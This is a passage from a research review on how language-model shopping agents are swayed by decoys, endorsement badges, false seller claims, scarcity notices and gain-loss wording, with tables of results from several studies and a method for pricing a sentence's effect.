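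Affonso let the platform use decoys in his simulated market. When no other bias was active, they changed consumer surplus by less than 1%. But in his formula for the buyer, a decoy just adds a bonus to another product's score, so the result depends on the size of that bonus and can't show how a language model would respond.

None of these experiments measures how much a language-model buyer loses when a seller adds a decoy. The bargaining experiments don't either, because their sellers never put a second, worse offer next to the first.

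The camera example illustrates such a measurement. Suppose each point of picture quality is worth $1 to the user. Camera A is then worth $60 and costs $50, a gain of $10, while B is worth $80 and costs $75, a gain of $5. If the decoy shifts 20% of all purchases from A to B, the user loses an average of $1 per purchase. An agent that buys the decoy itself pays $85 for something worth $75, leaving the user $20 worse off than with A.

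A user who values each point at $1.50 gains $40 from A and $45 from B, so the same decoy helps that user. An agent that knows the user's valuation can do this arithmetic and ignore the decoy. Decoys presumably have the most influence when the instructions leave the trade-off open, but that is also when it is hardest for others to judge which camera was better for the user. Researchers could address this problem by inventing the valuations, as Microsoft did for its simulated customers, and giving the agent only a rough description of them.

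### What a menu can reveal

It may be reasonable to change a choice when an option is added, if the new option carries information. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who is offered salmon or steak and orders the salmon. When the waiter adds that there are also snails and frogs' legs, the diner switches to steak. He doesn't want snails, but a restaurant that serves them probably has a good cook, and he wants steak only if it will be cooked well.

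The diner breaks both conditions, because the snails raise the chance that he orders steak from zero to 100% even though his tastes haven't changed. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in 1993 with the example of a man who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but who goes home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because he learns something about the first offer from the second.

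An agent looking at cameras could reason in the same way. A shop that stocks an $85 model may know more about cameras than one that stocks nothing above $75, and a third price gives the agent a better idea of what a given quality usually costs. Itzhak and colleagues' questions don't rule out this explanation, because they give no other indication of how ratings relate to prices. A seller who adds a decoy to exploit this reasoning gives the agent misleading evidence, as a seller who displays a false "best seller" badge does.

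The hiring experiment leaves much less room for an added option to be informative about the others. Valkanova and Yordanov state each candidate's qualifications in full and declare the two equally important, and a third applicant's CV gives no information about how long the first has worked with patients. The same applies to Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, since the agent already has the return and risk of each. In the Jev study, a similar label may legitimately help to define another. If a list contains both "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", each label covers less than it would alone. But adding a news topic still changed the odds, even though it does nothing to clarify a banking label.

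Even if a decoy conveys no information, it could change a model's choice while the model's preferences stay stable. The two nurses were equally good by the recruiter's criteria, so a model could be indifferent between them and let the decoy break the tie. The model might also be counting comparisons between the options. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes a rule for combining rankings on separate attributes, under which a decoy can reverse a choice without changing any of those rankings.

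A simple version gives each camera one point for every rival it beats on price and one for every rival it beats on quality. With only two cameras, A and B tie at one point each. Adding the decoy raises A to two points, because A beats it on price, and B to three, because B beats it on both price and quality. The agent now buys B, even though it has read every number correctly and still ranks A as cheaper and B as better.

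This rule can't fully explain GPT-4's choices. The recruiter experiments also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, in which a candidate is chosen more often when an added one makes it the middle option. For example, adding a nurse with 1 year of decision-making and 8 of patient care puts the nurse with 3 and 6 in the middle. Counting comparisons gives all three nurses two points each, so under the rule the middle one gains no advantage.

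## Endorsements, popularity claims and scarcity notices

A seller can add a claim to a product without changing the price, the layout or the range of products. Claims such as "best seller", "recommended by experts" and "only three left" are cues, which are sentences or badges that may make an agent more likely to choose the product they are attached to. The agent receives the seller's claim and the star rating as text in the same context, even though the seller just typed the claim and the shop may have calculated the rating from thousands of reviews.

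Such a claim, like the "best seller" badge on the camera, may be true, false or impossible to check from the product page. It may look the same in all three cases, so a sensible response depends on how often sellers who make such claims tell the truth.

### Ten sentences on a product page

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, measured the effect of single sentences with ABxLab, software that fetches each web page and makes the experimenters' changes before passing it to the agent. In their mock shop, the agent started with two product pages open in separate tabs and instructions to visit both, take notes and put the best product in the cart.

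In each trial, ABxLab either left both pages alone or added one of ten sentences below one product's title.

| Type of cue | What the two sentences claim |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | Leading experts highly recommend it; it is the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site |
| Popularity | It is a best seller; more than 50,000 customers have bought it |
| Scarcity | It is available only for the next hour; it is a limited edition |
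| Drawback | A newer version is available; the buyer can't return it |
| Offer | Shipping is free; the buyer gets a second one free |

The researchers counted a drawback as a cue in favor of the other product. Some of these sentences describe real differences in the deal, such as free shipping or the loss of the right to return a product, so an agent that responds to them is partly responding to the actual terms.

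The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. In the ordinary condition, each of the 50 pairs contained products from the same category, with ratings up to 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and prices up to 50% apart. The researchers then found new pairs with equal ratings, and finally used ABxLab to make the prices in those pairs equal too. These are the cues' average effects for some of the models, in percentage points.

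| Who chooses | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 9.9 | – | – |

Each effect is the difference in purchase rate between the product with the cue and its rival in the same pair. An effect of 53.3 points therefore means that GPT-5 bought the product with the cue about 77% of the time and its rival about 23%. In ordinary pairs, GPT-5's effect of 13.4 points means a split of about 57% to 43%.

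GPT-4.1 Nano was unaffected by the cues only because it nearly always bought whichever product it viewed first. When the products had equal ratings, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, usually favoring the product they viewed second.

The cues had more influence when the products differed less in rating and price. In ordinary pairs, GPT-5 favored the higher-rated product by 61.8 points. When ratings were equal, it favored the cheaper product by 75.5 points. The cue largely determined its choice only when prices were equal too. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents consider ratings first, then price, then the cue. Part of the change between the first two columns could come from the switch to new pairs of products. The last step avoids this problem because it changes only the prices within the same pairs, and it more than doubled the cue's effect on GPT-5.

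The Wirecutter endorsement had the largest effect in every condition, followed by the free second item and the "best seller" line. When ratings and prices were equal, all ten sentences shifted choices significantly. The free second item worked almost as well for durable goods such as mirrors and cameras (49 points) as for consumables such as cookies and cheese (58 points). A second mirror isn't worth much to most people, but at equal prices it costs nothing, so the agents did no harm by taking it.

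### Thirty people and the broken ties

Thirty people each made 50 choices among the ordinary pairs. In these pairs, 9 of the 17 models responded less to the cues than people did, including o3, GPT-5 Mini and both Llama models. Cherep and colleagues' own figures for cues therefore don't support their conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured.

People never saw the pairs with equal ratings and prices, so GPT-5's 53.3 points can't be compared with a human figure. The fair comparison is between 13.4 points for GPT-5 and 9.9 for people, a small difference. People also responded surprisingly little to ratings and prices. They favored the higher-rated product by 5 points and the cheaper one by 9.4, and neither effect was statistically significant. They may have chosen by features or appearance, or they may not have been trying very hard. Paying more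 attention to ratings and prices than these people did doesn't make an agent more gullible.

The largest effects in the table are weak evidence that cues cost users money, because they occurred when ratings and prices were equal. In those pairs the cue breaks a tie, as the badge did between the two $50 cameras, and the user pays the same either way, though one product may have suited a particular user better. A cue could more easily cost users money in the ordinary pairs, where the prices differed. Even there, an average effect combines cases where the cue was on the more expensive product with cases where it was on the cheaper one.

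Cues still affected choices when a third product was added, but remained weaker than ratings. In a follow-up with 20 sets of three products and no matching, cues shifted GPT-5's choices by 9.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 25.1. Being the highest-rated of the three had effects of 90.9 and 73.9 points, respectively.

### Badges from the platform

The sentences in ABxLab could have come from the seller or the shop. A badge such as "Overall Pick" comes from the platform, which has a reputation to protect and usually knows more about sales and returns than any one seller. Allouah and colleagues attached three badges at random in the mock shop with eight products on a page: "Overall Pick", "Sponsored" and a notice that only a few items remained. Their estimates imply the following changes for a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

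| Badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Pick | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Only a few remaining | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The agents evidently treated a platform recommendation as a sign of quality and an advertisement as a slight warning. Both responses would be reasonable in a real shop. Here the badges carried no information because the researchers assigned them at random, but the agents had no way to detect this.

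By the same arithmetic as for the top row, a rival without the "Overall Pick" badge could make up for it with a rating 0.22 stars higher with Claude, 0.10 stars higher with GPT-4.1 and 0.35 stars higher with Gemini. So the badge can easily decide between good products with similar ratings, but it won't rescue a bad one. (*A Cue's Hidden Price* converts the effects of sellers' own claims into money instead.)

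If a platform sold its endorsement badge to the highest bidder, the badge would be much more valuable than the "Sponsored" label. Selling it would also erode the trust that makes it effective, although an agent that shops from a single screenshot wouldn't notice the change.

### Popular, scarce and exclusive

Marketers have long used scarcity to hurry people into buying, but it often has no effect on language models and sometimes makes them less likely to buy. The notice about remaining stock had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose the product.

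Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, found the same contrast between popularity and scarcity when they rewrote product descriptions. They asked a model, as a customer would, for suggestions from ten invented products, with no limit on how many it could recommend. They ran each test 100 times, in random order, and compared how often the model recommended a product before and after the rewriting. These are the average changes for cameras in percentage points, with the number of cameras affected in parentheses.

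| Claim in the description | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with other customers | +14.2 (6) | +22.4 (8) | +17.0 (5) |
| On sale | +17.5 (4) | +22.3 (8) | +18.0 (2) |
| Nearly sold out | −17.3 (6) | −18.0 (1) | −22.0 (1) |
| For an exclusive group | −30.6 (9) | −44.6 (10) | −16.3 (4) |

The averages include only the cameras with a statistically significant change, so they overstate the effect on a typical camera. For example, Claude 3.7's 18-point drop for scarcity comes from one camera out of ten. Still, the direction of each cue's effect is consistent across models and is the same for coffee machines.

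The negative effects may be sensible. A product that is nearly sold out might be gone by the time the customer tries to buy it, and one for an exclusive group might not be meant for this customer. Such claims may attract a person who wants to own something rare, but that reason doesn't apply to an assistant recommending a camera to a stranger.

Favoring products that are advertised as on sale is harder to justify. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended products 23.8 percentage points more often when they were advertised as on sale, but only 11.8 points more often when the researchers halved the price. (Both averages again leave out products without a significant change.) The advertised discounts averaged about 26%, and the listed prices hadn't fallen. The question didn't mention a budget, so the model had little reason to look for the cheapest product, but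 a customer who cares about price would prefer the real discount.

The effects were weaker for real Amazon listings. A popularity claim raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rate for three of the ten laptops, from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%. Filandrianos and colleagues point out that real descriptions are longer and already full of sales talk, so one more claim has less effect. The larger effects found with short, invented listings may therefore not carry over to the open web, where buying agents mostly read longer ones.

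In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and made-up claims. They used skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. Given ten products with neutral descriptions, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. The researchers then compared the well-known brand with a single invented one and added sales language only to the invented brand's description. Without that language, the invented brand won about 4% of the time.

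| Claim about the invented brand | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or clinical evidence | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Popularity or testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% |

Scarcity notices had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Flash, the most recent of these models (late 2025), but a clinical trial that never took place persuaded it almost completely. An agent that ignores pressure can therefore still be easy to mislead with fake evidence.

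Exaggerating more didn't always help. When the researchers strengthened the claims about evidence, GPT-4o-mini's rate of choosing the invented brand rose from 69% to 92.5%, but Claude's fell from 55% to 9%. Combining clinical evidence with testimonials also lowered Claude's rate, to 21%. The exaggeration may have made the claims less credible to Claude, though the experiment can't establish the reason. Exaggerating is therefore risky for a seller who doesn't know which model is reading the page.

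The products differed only in their names and descriptions, so this experiment also tested how agents break ties. The invented evidence was worth as much as 0.17 stars of rating. Without any sales language, an invented brand beat the famous one half the time when its rating was only 0.075 stars higher.

### False credentials in a market

In Microsoft's simulated market, some businesses put false claims in the descriptions that customers' agents saw. One version listed Michelin Guide and James Beard honors that the restaurant had never received. Another included an invented review and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers. A third contained a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the business that made the claims.

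Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also fairly stable, and the manipulating business typically received less than one payment on average. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B paid it more when it displayed false credentials or claimed to be popular. GPT-4o, which is older but not small, was also vulnerable, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Planted instructions, the other kind of manipulation tested, affected the vulnerable models more than sales claims did and had some effect even on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

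A model that makes few payments to manipulators isn't always resisting them. Qwen3-14B sent them very little, but it rarely managed to complete a purchase from anyone.

GPT-4.1 largely resisted false credentials in the simulated market, but in ABxLab a single sentence shifted its choices by 30 points in ordinary pairs and 57 in matched ones. The most likely explanation is that the instructions differed. In ABxLab, the agent had to find "the best" of two products without knowing what the user cared about, so an expert's recommendation was relevant. In the simulated market, the customer wanted particular dishes and amenities at the lowest price, such as a plate of flautas and outdoor seating, and a Michelin award doesn't indicate whether a restaurant has outdoor seating. The market's claims were also much less subtle, with capital letters and several boasts at once, which may have made them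 easier to dismiss.

### False claims on a worse product

To show that a cue harms users, an experiment has to attach it to a product that is definitely worse. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, did this with 200 shopping requests. For each request, one product met all the customer's requirements and the others each missed one, such as the right brand or color. The researchers then added a false claim to one of the other products. The table gives the share of requests for which the model chose the right product before and after this change.

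| Model | More than 10,000 sold last month | Made by a prestigious brand | Flash sale or last one in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% → 66.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 86.0% → 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% → 71.0% | 89.5% → 84.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% → 62.5% | 86.5% → 76.5% | 86.5% → 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% → 55.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 72.0% → 72.5% |

The false sales figure lowered every model's accuracy, by 18.5 to 28.5 percentage points, and the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, did worst. Urgency misled only GPT-4o, a result consistent with the other experiments on scarcity.

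Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any claim was added ranged from 72% to 94% across parts of the shopping test, so a difference of a few points for that model means little. The effect of the sales figure is too large and too consistent across models to dismiss as this kind of variation.

Here the user does get a worse product, because it lacks a feature they asked for, and how much worse depends on the feature. A customer who gets a green kettle instead of a blue one may hardly mind, but one who gets a charger that doesn't fit their phone has wasted the whole price. Tang and colleagues didn't assign values to the requirements, so their results show the number of mistakes but not how serious they were.

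False claims also worked better when the best option was only slightly ahead of the others. A similar test with job applicants varied how much better the best candidate was. When that candidate beat the others on one of three criteria, a false recommendation from a chief executive lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5%. When the candidate was ahead on two criteria, accuracy was about 99% with or without the recommendation, and even planted instructions stopped working. A single mistake usually does the least harm when the options are close, but over thousands of purchases these small losses could still make false claims profitable for sellers.

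### When sellers rewrite their descriptions

A seller can also gain without lying. Allouah and colleagues had a language model act as a seller's agent and rewrite one product's description. The model received a picture of the page, a list of the product's features and every competitor's share of sales. Its instructions prohibited inventing features or stuffing the text with irrelevant keywords. The researchers recorded 200 purchases with the old description and 200 with the new one, using the same product arrangements on the page so that position couldn't explain any difference in purchases.

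The rewritten product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. However, the new description made no significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of product category and buyer. The six significant gains account for about 90% of the total. An iPhone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini, and a mousepad gained 21.8 with GPT-4.1. A single rewrite therefore costs a seller little and occasionally raises sales a lot, but it isn't a reliable way to raise them.

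A description that makes a product's real strengths easier to see could help the user. The new text would harm the user only if it drew the agent away from a better product, which the experiment did not measure.

Only one seller at a time rewrote its text in these tests. Chu and Hou examined what happens when competitors copy one another. Using the same list of ten skincare products, one of them from a well-known brand, they gradually added invented evidence to the other nine.

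| Invented brands that claim expert or clinical evidence | Recommendations that go to the well-known brand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 9 | 93.8% |

When only one brand made a false claim, it took about 80% of the recommendations. When all nine made such claims, the models went back to the name they recognized, and the nine shared the remaining 6.2%, or about 0.7% each. We would expect this if agents use a claim mainly to tell otherwise equal products apart, because a claim that nearly every product carries distinguishes none of them.

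However, once a competitor made a claim, the fictional brands without one received no recommendations. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand does better by making the claim whatever the others do, but the claims almost cancel out when every brand makes them. In such a market, an honest new brand would lose its customers to the first rival that fabricated a clinical trial.

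## The same facts in different words, and what wording is worth in money

Framing experiments present the same facts in two ways, such as "9 out of 10 keep it" and "1 out of 10 returns it". If the agent's choice changes with the wording, new information about the product can't be the reason. By contrast, an agent that pays extra for an endorsed product may be reasoning sensibly, because an endorsement can carry information.

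Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and there are two possible programs. One saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In another version, 400 people die for certain under the first program, while the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The two versions describe the same outcomes, yet people tend to prefer the sure program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

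### Lives saved and lives lost

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on a version of this choice and on similar ones about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. All six chose the sure option much less often when the text described losses. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose the sure option every time with the gain wording and 38% of the time with the loss wording.

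In other runs, the models could first read up to four cards with details such as each option's cost and timing. The gap shrank to 4 points for GPT-4.1, but for GPT-4o mini it was 66 points with four cards and 60 with none. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the sure option looked better under either wording.

Wording also affects advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about 240 decisions on health, money, careers and legal disputes, wording the odds in two ways, such as an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o mini was the least consistent at 63%, while GPT-5 changed its answer in 33% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%. Nearly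 all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases switched between yes and no.

Models trained to reason may be less swayed by wording when the problem has a numerical answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles with stated payoffs. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were insensitive to gain and loss wording, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were more sensitive to it than the 360 people who faced the same gambles. But Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice with the wording in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. A model can calculate a gamble's average payoff and get the same number from both wordings, but no formula determines whether an 80% chance of success justifies a medical treatment.

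### Putting a price on a sentence

None of these experiments shows what a user would lose in a shop. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, published in October 2026, measures in money the effect of adding a sentence to a product description. The researchers created twelve pairs of products, six of headphones and six of coffee machines. Both products in a pair had the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. The researchers added the sentence to one product's description and asked a model which of the two it would recommend to a customer. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's.

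The sentence's price-equivalent is the extra price at which the model chooses the product only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product when it costs *g* percent more, then

price-equivalent = the smallest *g* at which *S*(*g*) ≤ 50%

The researchers ran 24 trials for each pair at each of eight prices, and the main audit had 113,472 trials in total. The product with the sentence appeared first in exactly half of the trials, and each product in a pair had the sentence equally often.

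One of the popularity claims is "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with this line in all 144 trials. It kept choosing them more often than not until they cost 12.9% more, or about $17 on a $130 product. That figure pools six quite different pairs. For the pair priced at $129.99, the threshold was 10.0%, or $13, while GPT-4o still favored a $149.99 studio pair when it cost 26%, or $39, more.

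The price-equivalent differs from the average loss. If the seller charges exactly $17 more, half the users pay it and half pay nothing extra, so the average user pays $8.50 more. As with the badge on the camera, a true popularity claim may justify some of the extra.

That defense doesn't work for gain and loss wording. In this test, one product's description ended with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." Assuming that buyers who don't keep a product return it, both have the same return rate. GPT-4o still chose the "keep" product more than half the time until it cost 22.3% more, which on a $130 product is an extra $29 that gets the user nothing.

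| Sentence on the product (GPT-4o) | Chosen at equal prices (headphones) | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio (or coffee) experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
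| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| The housing has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| "25% of shoppers" (rival: "1 in 4 shoppers") | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At equal prices, adding nearly any sentence about a product made GPT-4o prefer it, but discounting the rival by a dollar or two was usually enough to reverse its choice. A study that reported only the equal-price choices would have ranked the scarcity notice above the gain wording, and the serial number almost level with the mention of experts.

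The gain wording differed because it made GPT-4o much less responsive to price. Without any added sentences, each extra percentage point on the price cut the odds of choosing a product by about two thirds. Each point cut them by about a quarter with the 10,000-customer claim, and by only about a tenth with the gain and loss wording.

Some changes of wording had no effect. GPT-4o showed no preference between "25%" and "1 in 4", or between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10. It probably responded to "returns" because that word sounds like bad news, which none of these wordings do.

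The content of the other claims mattered too. The recommendation by audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine. When the researchers gave the rival product a neutral sentence of similar length, the 10,000-customer claim was still worth 10.6%, so little of its effect came from the extra text alone.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad differences. When the researchers put the question to GPT-4o in four equivalent ways, the 10,000-customer claim was worth between 10.2% and 17.7%, and the gain wording between 14.0% and 19.3%. Their ranking reversed under one phrasing. Scarcity is worth so much less than either that rephrasing is unlikely to make up the difference.

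### A strong pull or a weak grip on prices

The researchers also tested other models in July 2026. The table gives price-equivalents for headphones. Its second column shows how often each model chose the more expensive of two identical products when neither had an added sentence.

| Model | Chooses the product that costs 10% more | 10,000 customers | Experts | Scarcity | Gain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
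| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |

Amazon's small model Nova Micro barely responds to prices. Without any sales language, it chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time, whether the difference was 10% or 80%. Its preference for the headphones with the popularity claim, even at more than double the price, therefore doesn't by itself show that it is unusually easy to sway with such claims.

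A price-equivalent combines two quantities, the pull of the sentence and the model's sensitivity to price. In the kind of scoring model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to their agents' choices, it is the ratio of the two:

price-equivalent = pull of the sentence / loss of score per percentage point

Suppose a sentence adds 2 to a product's score for each of two agents, so each chooses the product 88% of the time at equal prices. If each extra percentage point of price subtracts 1 from the score for the first agent and 0.1 for the second, the sentence is worth 2% of the price with the first and 20% with the second. A sentence can therefore have a low price-equivalent even when it strongly affects a model's choices, if the model is also very sensitive to price. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the headphones recommended by experts 75% of the time at equal prices, but stopped preferring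 them once they cost 1.6% more.

The distinction hardly affects what the user spends, because an agent that ignores prices overpays just as surely as one that believes sales talk, but it does matter when comparing how persuadable the models are. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B all avoid the more expensive of two identical products, so inattention to price is unlikely to explain the differences in their response to the gain wording. Claude's 7.6% is only a rough average, however, since its price-equivalents for individual pairs ranged from zero to more than 26%.

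### When 50% doesn't mean indifference

The researchers put the product with the sentence first in half the trials, so a model that always takes the first product chooses the one with the sentence 50% of the time. A 50% rate at equal prices therefore doesn't show that the sentence has no effect on a model. Llama-3.1-8B took the first product in about 97% of trials, so the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models.

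Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option, shows the same problem in a milder form. It scored exactly 50% with the gain and loss wording because it chose the first product every time when prices were equal. Unlike Llama-3.1-8B, it stopped doing this as soon as prices differed noticeably. Its price-equivalent of 0.0% means that the wording never overrode the order of the products, which is weaker evidence of resistance to wording than it first appears.

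The researchers also measured how much being listed first is worth by raising the price of the first of two identical products until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase needed was 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.2% for Llama-3.3-70B and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. It was more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why a good place is worth 3% or 113%

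These values differ from those in the mock shop ACES, where a move to the top row was worth 113% of the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and 91% with GPT-4.1. Much of the difference comes from price sensitivity, which is the denominator in the calculation. In ACES, a 10% price rise cut a product's odds of being chosen by about 14% with either model. In the audit, a rise of one percentage point cut those odds by about two thirds with GPT-4o.

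The agents had much better reason to follow price in the audit than in ACES, because the audit's two headphones were identical and the cheaper one was the better buy. The eight products in ACES differed in brand, features, rating and reviews as well as price, so a cheaper one could easily be worse. Cherep and colleagues also found that even doubling a product's price had only a modest effect on agents' choices. When Allouah and colleagues used eight identical products instead, Claude Sonnet 4 found the one with a 10% discount every time, consistent with the audit.

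This seems to contradict the finding that order matters most when nothing else distinguishes the options. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested how models choose between two software tools. When the listings were identical, GPT-5.4-nano chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. The gap was 47 points when the listings were equivalent but worded differently, and it disappeared when one tool didn't cover the region or language the task required. Order therefore decides most choices between identical options, but a small difference in price is enough to outweigh it. When products differ in many ways, order decides fewer choices, but a seller may have to cut the price a lot to make up for a bad position.

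The input format may also contribute, because the main audit used text and ACES used a picture of the page. The audit included a side experiment in which a vision model received both products in one screenshot. The model chose the first product every time at equal prices and 78% of the time when one product cost 30% more. If the more expensive product came first in half of these trials, the model must have chosen it at least 56% of the time when it came first, so first place was worth more than a 30% price difference. But pictures can't be the whole explanation, because Allouah and colleagues also found strong position effects with a plain text list.

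How much a seller should pay for a prominent place therefore depends on the competition. The audit's small values apply when a rival lists the same item next to the seller's, and the ACES values are a better guide when the products on the shelf differ.

### Comparing endorsements across studies

The same caution applies to estimates of what an endorsement is worth.

| Study | Endorsement | Model | Value |
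|---|---|---|---|
| *A Cue's Hidden Price* | Recommended by audio experts | GPT-4o | 19.8% higher price |
| *A Cue's Hidden Price* | Recommended by audio experts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% higher price |
| Chu and Hou | Expert or clinical evidence | Average of three models | 15.3% discount |
| Allouah and colleagues | "Overall Pick" badge | GPT-4.1 | 65% higher price |
| Allouah and colleagues | "Overall Pick" badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% higher price |
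| Allouah and colleagues | "Overall Pick" badge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 138% higher price |

The badge values are large partly for the same reason the top row's value is. Agents also have reason to trust a shop's badge more than a seller's own claim.

Chu and Hou estimate that the invented evidence helped an unknown skincare brand as much as a 15.3% discount would have. That discount makes the rival about 18% more expensive, which is close to the audit's figure for GPT-4o, but the match is probably a coincidence. Chu and Hou tested discounts and claims in separate experiments, not against each other. Success rates also rose slowly with the discount in this range, from 67% at the smallest discount to 79% at the next, so a slightly different success rate for the claim would have changed its estimated value considerably. By the same method, they estimate that being a well-known brand is worth a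 7.3% discount.

### Choosing the most profitable sentence

A seller can use price-equivalents to decide what to write. For each of five pairs of headphones, *A Cue's Hidden Price* measured the value of nine sentences with GPT-4o, three each about popularity, experts and scarcity. It then retested the most valuable sentence for each pair in new trials, so that a lucky first result wouldn't count. The chosen sentences were worth 22% of the price on average, compared with 9% for all nine.

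A seller could have obtained much of this gain without the audit, because the winning sentence was an expert recommendation in all five pairs. Comparing it with an average sentence also inflates the gain, because three of the nine sentences were scarcity notices, which the audit had already found to be nearly worthless.

Other changes to the text helped less. Twelve truthful rewrites of one description, all with the same facts and claims, were worth between 2.3% and 8.0%. The researchers found no sign that claims about popularity, experts and scarcity weaken or strengthen one another, which suggests that their effects add up when a seller combines them. But the researchers tested only six pairs of products, so they could have missed a moderate interaction. Chu and Hou's experiments with Claude also showed that combining claims can backfire.

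### A replacement or a treat

The user's own message can also change an agent's choice. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) tested 12 models on 140,000 product choices. The models chose between a standard and a better version of each of 100 products, such as fishing reels and chef's knives. The better version typically cost 2.2 times as much. The question followed a sentence or two from the shopper that made the purchase sound either practical or pleasurable. The contexts for the chef's knife follow.

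| | Practical | Pleasurable |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The old knife is worn, and the shopper wants a replacement "without overpaying" | The shopper is curious and considering an upgrade |
| Shop | A comparison page sorted by price | A curated page with notes from staff |
| Payment | Checking account | Birthday gift card |
| Occasion | An ordinary purchase | A treat after a demanding project |
| Focus | Completing the purchase and comparing trade-offs | How the knife would improve the experience of using it |

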